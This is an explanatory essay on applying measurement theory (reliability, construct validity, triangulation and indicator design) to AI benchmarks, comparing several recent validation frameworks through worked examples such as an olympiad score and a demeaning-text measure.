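# Measuring AI systems with several indicators: what measurement theory recommends and how far benchmark design follows it

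## Background: constructs, indicators, reliability and validity

Measurement theory is the study of how to infer things people cannot observe, such as intelligence, from things they can, such as answers on a test. Psychologists, educational testers and political scientists developed it during the twentieth century because much of what they wanted to study (ability, anxiety, political ideology, social class) cannot be measured directly. People who evaluate artificial intelligence have the same problem. A developer or regulator wants to know whether a language model can reason or is safe, but has only test scores as evidence.

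The standard advice is to define the property first, check that the scores repeat, and then compare several different indicators of the property instead of relying on one. Social scientists call this comparison triangulation, after the surveyor's technique of locating a distant point by sighting it from more than one known position. The technique works because a mistake at one position is unlikely to recur in the same way at another.

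### One score and one claim

Suppose a language model correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and someone concludes from this that the model "reasons like an expert". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses a very similar case to distinguish terms that people who discuss AI tend to confuse.

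Each olympiad problem is an *item*. The *instrument* is the whole procedure that turns the model's behaviour into a number: the twenty items, the wording of the prompt, the marking rules and the final arithmetic. The *score* is that number, here 75%. "Reasons like an expert" is a *claim*, an assertion that someone bases on the score. The claim is about mathematical reasoning or, read more broadly, reasoning in general. Either is a *construct*, a property that people cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour. Accuracy on olympiad problems is an *indicator*, an observable variable that people treat as a sign of the construct. Other possible indicators include the grades that mathematicians give the model's proofs and its success at finding the error in someone else's argument.

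Some claims involve no construct. For example, an evaluator could test the claim that the same model would also do well on exercises from a linear algebra textbook by giving it the exercises. Salaudeen and colleagues call a directly measurable target like this a *criterion*. They judge that the olympiad score supports the textbook claim much better than the claim about expert reasoning because olympiad problems often use undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That reason is debatable, since the contest keeps to secondary-school mathematics, but an evaluator could check the textbook claim directly in an afternoon. The claim about expert reasoning has no such quick test. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and olympiad accuracy carries little information about any of these. A claim needs more evidence the further it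 goes beyond what the evaluator measured.

### How a benchmark produces its score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring method, which evaluators run on many models to compare them. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST called automated benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument" and added that consistent practices to support their validity are only beginning to emerge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July 2026 with more detailed guidance. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union produced it, and it covers the decisions behind any benchmark score: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its responses.

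Each of those decisions can change the 75% figure. Past olympiad papers are public, so a model may have seen the problems and their solutions during training. Evaluators call this *contamination*, and keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk. The prompt adds instructions to each problem, such as to show the working and finish with a single number. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another and understate its ability, but giving each model its own best prompt makes the models less directly comparable. The Network says the choice should depend on the purpose of the evaluation.

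When queried, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, a process called *sampling*, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A short program can mark a multiple-choice letter or a final number, but a written proof needs a human marker or an *LLM judge*, a second language model that scores the first one's answers, often against a rubric. The Network advises evaluators to check automatic marks against human marks on a representative sample, and warns that the decision to automate pushes them towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. For example, contestants at the real olympiad write proofs, so a benchmark that marks only final answers costs less to run but measures something narrower.

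The evaluator also chooses how to combine repeated attempts into a score. Suppose the model gets four attempts at each of the twenty problems, and solves twelve problems every time, six on two attempts, and two never. It succeeds on 60 of the 80 attempts, or 75%. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds gives 18 out of 20, or 90%, while requiring all four attempts to succeed gives 12 out of 20, or 60%. All three scores describe the same attempts, but a claim about the best the model can do would call for the second, and a claim about dependable performance for the third.

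### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows two questions to explain how social scientists judge a measurement: "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when the thing measured has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model used his pupils' test results to rate his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers do not change that much in a year, so the model's ratings were unreliable.

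Classical test theory, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarise, puts the idea into an equation. An observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the share of the variation between test-takers' scores that does not come from random error. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 100, and random error accounts for 20 of it, reliability is 80/100, or 0.8. The phrase "true score" misleads many readers, because T is the average that a test-taker would reach over endless repetitions of the same procedure. If the procedure always adds ten points for something irrelevant, those ten points are part of T.

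*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing also define it this way, as a property of the interpretation, although some theorists treat it as a property of the test itself. Under the standards' definition, the 75% score can be good evidence that a system solves many problems of this type but poor evidence that it reasons like an expert.

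A score can be highly reliable and still invalid for the claim people base on it. The Stanford textbook chapter *Validity* describes a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs and whose internal checks find no problems. The benchmark's items were copied from a popular programming tutorial site, and the top models turn out to be the ones that trained on that site, so the scores measure memory for particular solutions. The olympiad score could have the same fault. If the model has memorised published solutions to fifteen of the twenty problems, it will score 75% on every run, but perhaps only 10% on twenty new problems of equal difficulty. Repeat runs on the old problems would not expose this, because a model can reproduce memorised solutions as consistently as it can solve problems it has the skill to solve.

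Memorisation is one source of what the psychologist Samuel Messick called construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Such variance can also lower scores, as when a model solves a problem but writes the answer in a format that the marking program rejects. Messick's other main threat to validity was construct under-representation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. A set of olympiad problems with no test of common sense under-represents reasoning in general, even if the problems are new and the marking is careful. Repeating the test does not reduce either threat, but evidence of a different kind might.

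### Where the advice to use several indicators came from

Early testers considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. That suits an employer who cares only about later job performance, but it fails for something like anxiety, where no single outcome can serve as the standard. A committee of the American Psychological Association, working from 1950 to 1954, introduced the term *construct validity* to address this problem, and two of its members explained it in Cronbach and Meehl (1955), *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating, but if someone says that it measures proneness to anxiety, another person could reply that it measures academic ambition. Suppose the test also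 correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxiety then explains the results much better than ambition does. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations behind such reasoning a *nomological network*, and they held that a test cannot be validated as a measure of a construct that has no such network. They also cited a distinction about coaching that carries over to AI training. A test can still be said to measure intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' school work along with their test scores, but not if it raises only the scores.

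Four years later Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explained why the additional evidence should come from different methods. They argued that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait or merely because both are questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske therefore placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between maximally similar methods (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). Agreement between two sets of olympiad problems marked by the same program is closer to reliability, while agreement between an olympiad score and a mathematician's judgement of the model's work on an unfamiliar question is closer to validity. Their matrix, a table of correlations among several traits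 each measured in several ways, also checks that measures of different traits do not correlate too strongly. They quoted the philosopher Herbert Feigl's phrase "triangulation in logical space", which Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966) developed into practical advice in *Unobtrusive Measures*. They complained that social scientists relied almost entirely on interviews and questionnaires, and collected alternatives, such as the rate at which a Chicago museum had to replace worn floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks. Tile wear is a crude measure of popularity, but it does not share the weaknesses of a questionnaire. They wrote that the most persuasive evidence comes from "a triangulation of measurement processes", provided there is reason to believe that the sources of error differ.

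The sociologist Norman Denzin broadened the term. Denzin (1970), in *The Research Act*, argued that no single method, theory or observer captures everything relevant, and his later encyclopedia entry, *Triangulation* (2015), sets out four kinds:

- *Data triangulation* varies the times, places and people studied. For the olympiad claim, an evaluator might take problems from other years and other contests.
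- *Investigator triangulation* uses several observers, for example markers from different laboratories.
- *Theory triangulation* interprets the same material under more than one theory. Someone could read the model's solutions first as deduction and then as recall of similar solutions.
- *Methodological triangulation* uses more than one method, such as a written test together with observation of mathematicians who work with the model.

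Most writers now use "triangulation" to mean comparison between different methods, as Schreier, Echterhoff and colleagues (2023) note in *Varianten der Triangulation*. Denzin himself moved away from the original purpose. By 2015 he held that researchers should not expect the different pictures produced by different methods to fit together, and he described interpretive triangulation as an alternative to validation. That position suits the study of social life better than it suits an evaluator who has to decide whether a claim about a model is true, so the older sense is the one that matters for benchmarks.

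Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought this tradition to AI researchers. They observed that measurement modelling was largely missing from computer science, and that practitioners therefore tended to confuse a construct with whatever they had used to measure it. One of their cases concerns software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software used the cost of a patient's care as the indicator of how much care the patient needed. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, because cost also depends on access to care, and in one such system only 18% of the patients selected were Black. A second, independent indicator of need, such as the patients' health, showed that cost was a poor measure of need. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) later applied the same framework to LLM judges, which are also instruments that need validation.

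Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, recommended psychometric methods for general-purpose AI but warned against simply giving models tests designed for people. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire can substantially change a language model's answers. An indicator's link to a construct in people also may not hold in machines. For example, faster processing goes with higher cognitive ability in humans, but smaller language models are typically faster than larger ones. A century of experience with human test-takers supports the inference that a teenager who solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems can almost certainly also follow an ordinary argument and notice an absurd answer. For a language model, each of those further abilities needs separate evidence.

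## What the frameworks recommend

Salaudeen and colleagues developed the idea that broader claims need more evidence into a full framework. They intended it mainly for people who must judge claims based on existing benchmarks, because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

The evaluator first writes the claim down and decides whether its object is a criterion, which someone can measure directly, or a construct. The evaluator then checks whether the benchmark measured that object. If it didn't, the evaluator decides whether the score supports the claim directly or through a construct. For example, the evaluator might argue that olympiad accuracy predicts accuracy on linear algebra exercises because the two have been correlated in other models. Or the evaluator might argue that olympiad accuracy shows mathematical reasoning, which leads to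 good results on the exercises. The second argument needs more evidence because either of its steps can fail.

The answers determine how much attention each of five kinds of validity needs:

- *Content validity* concerns whether the items cover the subject of the claim. Experts usually judge this by comparing the items with a description of the subject.
- *Criterion validity* concerns whether the score tracks something outside the test. It is predictive if the outcome comes later, and concurrent if the comparison is with an established measure taken at the same time.
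- *Construct validity* concerns whether the score reflects the construct. It has a structural part (the items group into the sub-skills that theory expects), a convergent part (the score agrees with other measures of the construct) and a discriminant part (the score differs from measures of other constructs).
- *External validity* concerns whether the result holds in other settings, with other formats and at other times.
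- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the score. For example, the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, so a benchmark that tracks risk poorly could create a false sense of security.

Content and external validity always need checking. Criterion validity matters most when an evaluator measures one observable thing to make a claim about another. A claim about a construct needs all five types of validity, especially construct validity.

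Salaudeen and colleagues demonstrate this with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a model answers such questions accurately. Experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge, although some subfields may have too many. A broader claim, that the model can answer scientific questions in general, also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, such as on real graduate examinations. The paper that introduced GPQA has no such evidence. The broadest claim, about general reasoning, would need evidence that GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning, which nobody had checked, and that they reflect more than knowledge and memory. The benchmark's creators did compare models with people who could search the web,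 which partly separates reasoning from knowledge. But those people had limited time, which may have made the questions harder for them in ways unrelated to reasoning.

This approach lets an evaluator use an imperfect test whose score reliably predicts some outcome, without knowing which construct the score reflects. For claims about constructs, however, Salaudeen and colleagues rely on a nomological network, the web of expected relations that Cronbach and Meehl described. They call an explicit network for AI constructs "a missing piece" and leave building one to others. Their guidance is therefore more complete for claims that an evaluator could test directly than for claims about reasoning or safety.

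### Seven ways to question a measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, start earlier, before any measurement. They adapt a four-level scheme from political science that runs from a loose idea to the final measurements. They mainly recommend writing an explicit definition of the concept, with its indicators and a rule for combining them, before building an instrument. They offer seven "lenses", each a different source of evidence about validity, and apply them to both the definition and the instrument.

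Their running example is a measure of how much of a language model's output demeans social groups. The definition lists phrases to look for, such as comparisons of a group to an animal or a disease, and human annotators count them. *Face validity* means that the definition and the instrument look reasonable. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs. *Content validity* requires closer inspection by people with relevant expertise. Disabled people might object that the list omits phrases that call them "inspirational", and an auditor might find a bug that drops one type of phrase from the total.

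To check *convergent validity*, the evaluator compares the scores with those from an already validated instrument for the same or a similar concept. To check *discriminant validity*, the evaluator compares them with scores for a different concept. When measuring demeaning text, for example, the different concept could be hostile text. Demeaning text is often hostile too, so the evaluator should worry if the two sets of scores are either nearly identical or almost unrelated. Some mathematical benchmarks have a problem with discriminant validity because their scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with mathematical reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) later examined the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks.

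*Hypothesis validity* means that the scores confirm something already known, for example that users often complain about demeaning output. *Predictive validity* means that the scores predict something outside the definition, such as whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups. *Consequential validity* covers the effects of measuring. For example, a company that suppresses every flagged output might also block useful answers to members of a group who want help writing about their own lives.

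Wallach and colleagues also explain how to trace a failed check to its cause. If two instruments are based on the same definition but their scores differ, at least one instrument is probably faulty. If they are based on different definitions, the fault could be in a definition, an instrument or both. When scores fail to confirm a known hypothesis, the evaluator can repeat the test with a second instrument based on the same definition. If the second instrument's scores confirm the hypothesis, the first instrument is probably faulty.

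This reasoning requires a second instrument, and the convergent check requires one that is already validated. The first evaluator to measure a construct has no such instrument and must rely on the other lenses until one exists.

### Instructions for triangulation

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives the most explicit instruction to triangulate. Costa set out to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones and found that the public record could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. Of the 62 systems audited, 43 had an estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, and 26 had a "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Only seven systems had both measures.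 The gaps were systematic, because all 35 systems with publicly available weights had a compute estimate and none had a time horizon.

Comparing two indicators presents the same obstacle, because the comparison can include only systems with scores on both. Costa also found problems with how analysts link successive versions of a benchmark and with the number of results that came from a single source.

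For forecasts that use words such as "reasoning" or "autonomy", Costa recommends triangulation in one sentence with four parts:

1. Specify the construct in advance.
2. Seek convergent evidence from more than one instrument.
3. Test discriminant and criterion validity.
4. Inspect failures at the level of single items or of the process that produced the answer.

For the olympiad claim, the first instruction stops an evaluator from redefining "reasoning" afterwards to fit whichever scores went up. To follow the second, the evaluator might add a set of written proofs that mathematicians mark. The third would involve checking that the scores differ from scores on a test of factual recall, and that they track something outside the tests, such as how much the model helps working mathematicians. The fourth means reading the five problems that the model got wrong. The marking program may have rejected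 two correct answers because of their format. Costa includes this step because benchmark audits have found that faulty items and irrelevant changes of wording can move a score when the ability has not changed.

Costa does not specify how many instruments to use beyond "more than one", or how strongly they must agree to count as converging. Costa also gives no advice for an evaluator whose instruments agree with each other but fail to predict the outside criterion.

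*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) offers a fuller procedure. The evaluator first draws the network, which sets out the tasks that make up reasoning and which other abilities should or should not correlate with it. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported hierarchy of human cognitive abilities. Next, the evaluator builds and validates a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. A weighted average of the task scores becomes the reasoning score. The evaluator then checks whether, across many models, that score correlates with others as the network predicts. For example, it should correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence.

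The last step is to resolve conflicts. Suppose a model scores extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. One of the benchmarks may be faulty, or the theory may be wrong about language models. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. Freiesleben sees no straightforward solution, but thinks evaluators should often doubt the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That default is reasonable, though it could protect a mistaken theory. Cattell–Horn–Carroll describes people, and a language model may really combine strong reasoning with weak working memory. Freiesleben accepts that the network may need revision, but gives no rule for when an evaluator should stop repairing the benchmark and change the theory.

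### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Definition | Reliability | Number of indicators | When indicators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaudeen and colleagues | State the claim; decide whether its object is a criterion or a construct; place constructs in a network | Only as a risk: measurement error can weaken convergent validity | "Many" evaluations, but the worked example uses one | No procedure; a warning that conflicts may arise where no network exists |
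| Wallach and colleagues | Write an explicit definition, with indicators and a rule for combining them, before building the instrument | Not among the seven lenses; pilot studies to find inconsistent annotation | A set of indicators, plus other validated instruments for comparison; no number | Suspect an instrument if the definitions match; otherwise a definition, an instrument or both |
| Costa | Specify the construct in advance | Not in the four-part instruction; the wider audit covers replication and testing conditions | More than one instrument | No procedure |
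| Freiesleben | Draw the network before building any benchmark | Nothing under that name; separate benchmarks of one task should correlate strongly | Benchmarks for every task in the network, and for related abilities | Often doubt the benchmark first; revise the network if necessary |

All four frameworks put definition first. They give much less guidance on reliability, and none requires the evaluator to estimate it before comparing indicators. This matters because random error in either of two tests pulls the correlation between them towards zero. An evaluator who has not measured that error may mistake noise for evidence that the tests measure different constructs. Reliability's absence from the 2025 list of lenses is also surprising, because Wallach co-wrote the earlier *Measurement and Fairness*, which placed reliability beside validity.

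The last column offers almost as little guidance. When one indicator supports a claim and another contradicts it, Wallach and colleagues help an evaluator locate a fault, and Freiesleben suggests where to look first. Neither explains what to report about the system in the meantime.

### What makes a test valid

These frameworks involve an underlying dispute about what validity is a property of. Messick, the educational theorist Michael Kane and the professional testing standards all treat it as a property of the interpretation or use of a score. Kane's version has two components, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning. The *interpretation or use argument* sets out the reasoning from a score to a conclusion or decision, and the *validity argument* tests that reasoning. In the olympiad case, someone might reason from 75% on these twenty problems to similar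 success on new ones, then to good mathematical reasoning, and then to the conclusion that the model would make a good tutor. Each step needs its own support, and a failure at the last step would not undermine the earlier ones.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition in *The Concept of Validity*. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in temperature move the mercury. Under this definition, validity is a property of the test, and whether people use its results wisely is a separate issue. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this definition for AI because it leaves out how people use scores to make decisions.

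The two views give different weight to agreement between tests. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.9 across thirty models. On the argument-based view, the value of that result depends on the claim it is used to support. If someone claims only that the cheaper benchmark can replace the other for ranking similar models, the correlation is most of the evidence they need. If the claim is about reasoning, they must also rule out other explanations for the correlation, such as training data that contained the solutions to both benchmarks.

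On the causal view, the correlation cannot make either benchmark valid, because memory of published solutions could produce both sets of scores. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's verdict that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". The Stanford textbook chapter *Validity* adds that two separate but related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations as one general ability that affects every score, so no number of scores from the same tests can show which structure is real.

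Disagreement can also be interpreted in more than one way. According to the textbook, if two "reasoning" benchmarks produce uncorrelated scores, at least one of them has poor construct validity. On the causal view, there may instead be no single attribute called reasoning for either of them to measure. But if the thirty models are almost equally able, most of the differences between their scores will be noise, and even two good tests will correlate weakly. Salaudeen and colleagues list this narrow spread of scores among the risks to convergent validity.

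Against Borsboom, Freiesleben defends the use of correlations, arguing that a real common cause should produce systematic correlations among its effects. If a set of benchmarks lacks the expected correlations, it therefore has a problem, although finding them does not prove a common cause. He also doubts that anyone can yet apply the causal standard to language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and researchers studying the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

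*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) agrees with Borsboom and argues that AI researchers are unusually well placed to meet his standard. Cognitive scientists can rarely change one thing in a person's mind and watch the result, but AI researchers can intervene on a model directly. For example, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same data, but leave past olympiad solutions out of one copy's training. If that copy does much worse on the old problems but equally well on new ones, memory produced a large part of the original score. Experiments like this can expose a false cause, but confirming the right one is harder. Researchers would have to raise a model's reasoning ability while keeping everything else the same, and according to the textbook, such clean interventions are rare.

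Some tests could satisfy both camps. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and causes visible damage, and researchers can compare the software's results with ophthalmologists' diagnoses. No comparable account exists of what reasoning and safety are or how they produce a score. The paper concludes that because indicators can also agree through a shared bias, their agreement supports validity only when someone can explain why they measure the intended property.

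In practice, an evaluator can draw on both accounts. The textbook defines validity by Borsboom's standard and treats Messick's gathering of evidence as the way to work towards it, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* also treats the two accounts as complementary. Combining them is more useful for claims about constructs than choosing one, because the causal standard gives the evaluator a reason to keep looking after two tests agree, and the argument-based approach helps identify which assumption to test next.

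### Objections, and how much evidence is enough

Wallach and colleagues answer several objections they have heard in conversation, including that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer enough as people use AI systems in more real settings, and that a standard process would make it easier to see when two measurements are comparable. Their reply establishes that existing tests have serious flaws, but they offer no trial comparing the new process with current practice to show that it leads evaluators to better decisions.

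Other critics say they already check their instruments against labelled data, which are examples that people have marked with the correct answer. Wallach and colleagues consider this just one, very narrow form of validation. Abstract concepts have no universally agreed labels, so the labels need validation too.

The remaining objections are mostly about the work involved. Some evaluators have no time or money to consult social scientists. Wallach and colleagues reply that the framework does not require it, though it is probably wise when the stakes are high. They agree that persuading the field to adopt the framework will be a lot of work, but say the same of any other way of improving evaluation. They point out that computer scientists have benefited before from separating what a system should do from how it does it, as when IBM separated the logical design of its System/360 computers from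 the hardware in the 1960s. The analogy makes the benefit plausible, but Wallach and colleagues have no figures on how much time and money the seven kinds of checks take or how often they change a conclusion, which an evaluator with a deadline would want to know. They also warn that better measurements will not automatically lead to better products or policies.

Evaluators need to know when they have checked an instrument enough. Wallach and colleagues write of instruments that are "sufficiently valid", but say in a footnote that there are "no definitive answers" about what that means. They advise a higher standard of evidence for high-stakes uses, and want every measurement to come with a description of the definition, the instrument and the checks the evaluator carried out.

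Salaudeen and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, in place of a fixed threshold. The people involved agree beforehand how much risk they will accept, mark where the evidence is weak or strong, and require more evidence where an error would do more harm. A claim about reasoning in medical triage would need independent replication, while a claim about reasoning in puzzle games could go ahead with less evidence. Developers, subject experts and outside auditors then review the case together and publish their reasons. Two careful panels could still disagree about whether a correlation of 0.6 between two reasoning tests is high enough. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that the same claim and the same evaluation can justify going ahead in one context and holding back in another.

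## Turning a concept into a definition and a set of indicators

Anyone judging whether a correlation of 0.6 between two reasoning tests is high enough has to first say what both tests are supposed to measure. Wallach and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on this step, in a four-level scheme they adapted from a 2001 paper by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier.

### Four levels, from a loose idea to a number

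The first level, the *background concept*, is everything that people mean by a word. The second, the *systematized concept*, is the explicit definition, with its indicators and the rule for combining them. The *instrument* applies that definition, and the *measurements* are the resulting numbers. Wallach and colleagues keep the definition separate from the instrument so that more people can debate it. Someone with no technical training can object to a written definition, but few outsiders can find the same choice when it appears only in a scoring program.

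In the example of demeaning text, the background concept covers every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one. The evaluators first choose some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition, such as text "with dehumanizing or offensive associations" or text that makes people feel less secure or less respected. Readers could still disagree about whether many sentences fit the definition, so the evaluators turn to research in fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics, where scholars often identify demeaning text by particular linguistic patterns. Each pattern becomes an indicator, which is a count of how often the pattern occurs in one output. The score is the sum of these counts.

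Here are invented counts for two outputs:

| Pattern | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Equates the group with an animal | 1 | 0 |
| Calls for treating the group like animals | 1 | 0 |
| Equates the group with an object | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the group the qualities of an object | 0 | 3 |
| Equates the group with a disease or disorder | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **3** | **4** |

Output A scores 3 and output B scores 4. But output A calls for treating people like animals, which many readers would consider worse than anything in output B. If the definition counted each such call three times, output A would score 5 and output B would still score 4. The counts are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the rule for combining them. The definition should include that rule so that people can challenge it.

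The evaluators next decide who will count the instances of each indicator. Sociolinguists know how to identify the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) probably cost the least but may need more training. The annotators need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to show where they disagree. Some indicators are abstract, and annotators may disagree, for example, about when a remark gives someone the qualities of an object. Wallach and colleagues say that evaluators may have to apply the whole framework again to an indicator they cannot observe directly.

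Finally, the evaluators choose which outputs to measure. The meaning of a total of 7 depends on whether outputs A and B came from a random sample of ordinary conversations or from prompts that testers wrote to provoke the model.

A precise definition can still be a bad one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could count such responses accurately, but the count would not measure safety.

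### From a capability to test items

Wallach and colleagues say little about how to write test items. *Evidence-centered benchmark design*, which Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapted from a method for designing educational tests, covers this step more fully. The designers begin with the intended use of the benchmark: which systems they will test, who will use the results, and what those people should conclude from them. They then work through five modules. Suppose a school wants to choose a model to tutor pupils in mathematics:

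1. *Capability.* The designers define what they want to measure and connect it to the intended use. The school might choose the ability to find the first wrong step in a pupil's solution.
2. *Content.* They build a pool of items that should produce evidence of that capability, such as 400 pupils' solutions with known errors.
3. *Adaptation.* They decide how to present the items, including the wording of the prompt, so that no model does badly merely because the format does not suit it.
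4. *Assembly.* They select the items to use. If the school can afford to run only 80, it needs enough examples of each kind of error.
5. *Evidence.* They turn each response into a value, such as 1 if the model identifies the right step and 0 if it does not, and then combine the values into a score.

For each module, designers describe their choice, justify it with a hypothesis about why it will work, and support that hypothesis with theory or data. In the adaptation module, for example, the school might assume that one prompt suits every model and support this by trying several prompts on a few items. Liu and colleagues turned these requirements into a worksheet of 20 questions, which people can also use to examine an existing benchmark.

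They tried it on three benchmarks: BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions; SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks; and HELM, a much larger collection meant to "assess language models in their totality". They found that capabilities were poorly defined and that the creators had not justified or validated many design choices. Because this kind of analysis relies on published documents, it cannot show whether a missing check was never made or just never written up. The difference matters little to a benchmark's users, who cannot rely on evidence they have never seen.

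### From a workplace to a construct

An organisation deciding whether to adopt an AI system may have only a set of worries and no particular capability in mind. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe how to turn such worries into constructs. Evaluators interview the people who will use the system or feel its effects, and read documents such as policies and process maps. They group what they learn into named constructs, then look for observable signs of each. They record the workflow, constructs, possible indicators and open questions in a *Context Brief*.

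Holmes and colleagues use the example of an invented rail company with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank job applicants. Staff ask whether the tool will save time or create extra work, which becomes the construct "productivity". Their worry that colleagues will depend on the tool and lose critical skills becomes "over-reliance". The brief also describes a *linking mechanism*, a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. Here, recruiters under time pressure may simply accept the candidates at the top of the list. The evaluators therefore need to know how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether they read the software's summary before the application itself. Running the model on a fixed set of questions can't show this, because over-reliance depends partly on the recruiters and their workload.

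Context specification is also the first of six stages in a longer evaluation process that *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) applies to a school chatbot. The first concern is that teachers and pupils will let the chatbot make decisions for them. The evaluators narrow this to changes in how people review content and hand over decisions. They then choose a behaviour to observe, such as whether a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. Evidence can come from quizzes, chat transcripts and records of what the teacher did next.

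This approach can uncover constructs that a benchmark designer would never consider, but it leaves much of the definition unfinished. The rail example has no rule for scoring over-reliance. A recruiter who accepts 95% of the rankings may be relying on the tool too much, or the rankings may be right 95% of the time. Holmes and colleagues say that the brief has no final metrics and that the method still needs trials in real organisations. Many of these, they say, lack the necessary expertise or up-to-date documents. Schwartz and colleagues add that collecting evidence from people at work is slower and more expensive than running automated tests.

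### Indicators that reflect a construct and indicators that form it

Wallach and colleagues ask for a definition that explains how the concept "either causes or is defined by" what people can observe. Indicators are *reflective* if the concept causes them and *formative* if they make up the concept, and the two kinds need different tests of validity.

Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, use melancholia as an example of a construct with reflective indicators. Melancholia causes low mood, tiredness and poor sleep, so a person who has more of it should score higher on all three. For each indicator,

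y = λη + ε

where y is the score on the indicator, η is the construct, λ is the strength of the construct's effect and ε is error. Suppose every variable is on a standard scale with a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated. Two indicators should then correlate at the product of their λ values. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the expected correlation is 0.56. Removing one indicator makes the measurement less precise but does not change the construct.

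Life stress works differently. Its indicators might include losing a job, getting divorced and a death in the family. Nobody expects these events to occur together, but each adds to the total:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here each x is an indicator, each γ is its weight, and ζ stands for whatever the chosen indicators leave out. Formative indicators can have positive, negative or zero correlations with one another. Removing one can change what the construct means. For example, life stress without bereavement is a different concept.

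Doctors and midwives use the Apgar score to assess newborn babies, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs: skin colour, heart rate, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. According to *Health indices for the evaluation and monitoring of health in children*, clinicians consider a total between 7 and 10 reassuring. The total makes sense as a formative score because the five signs together define the condition being measured. The fit is imperfect because a lack of oxygen can lower several signs at once, but the score is useful even when the signs disagree.

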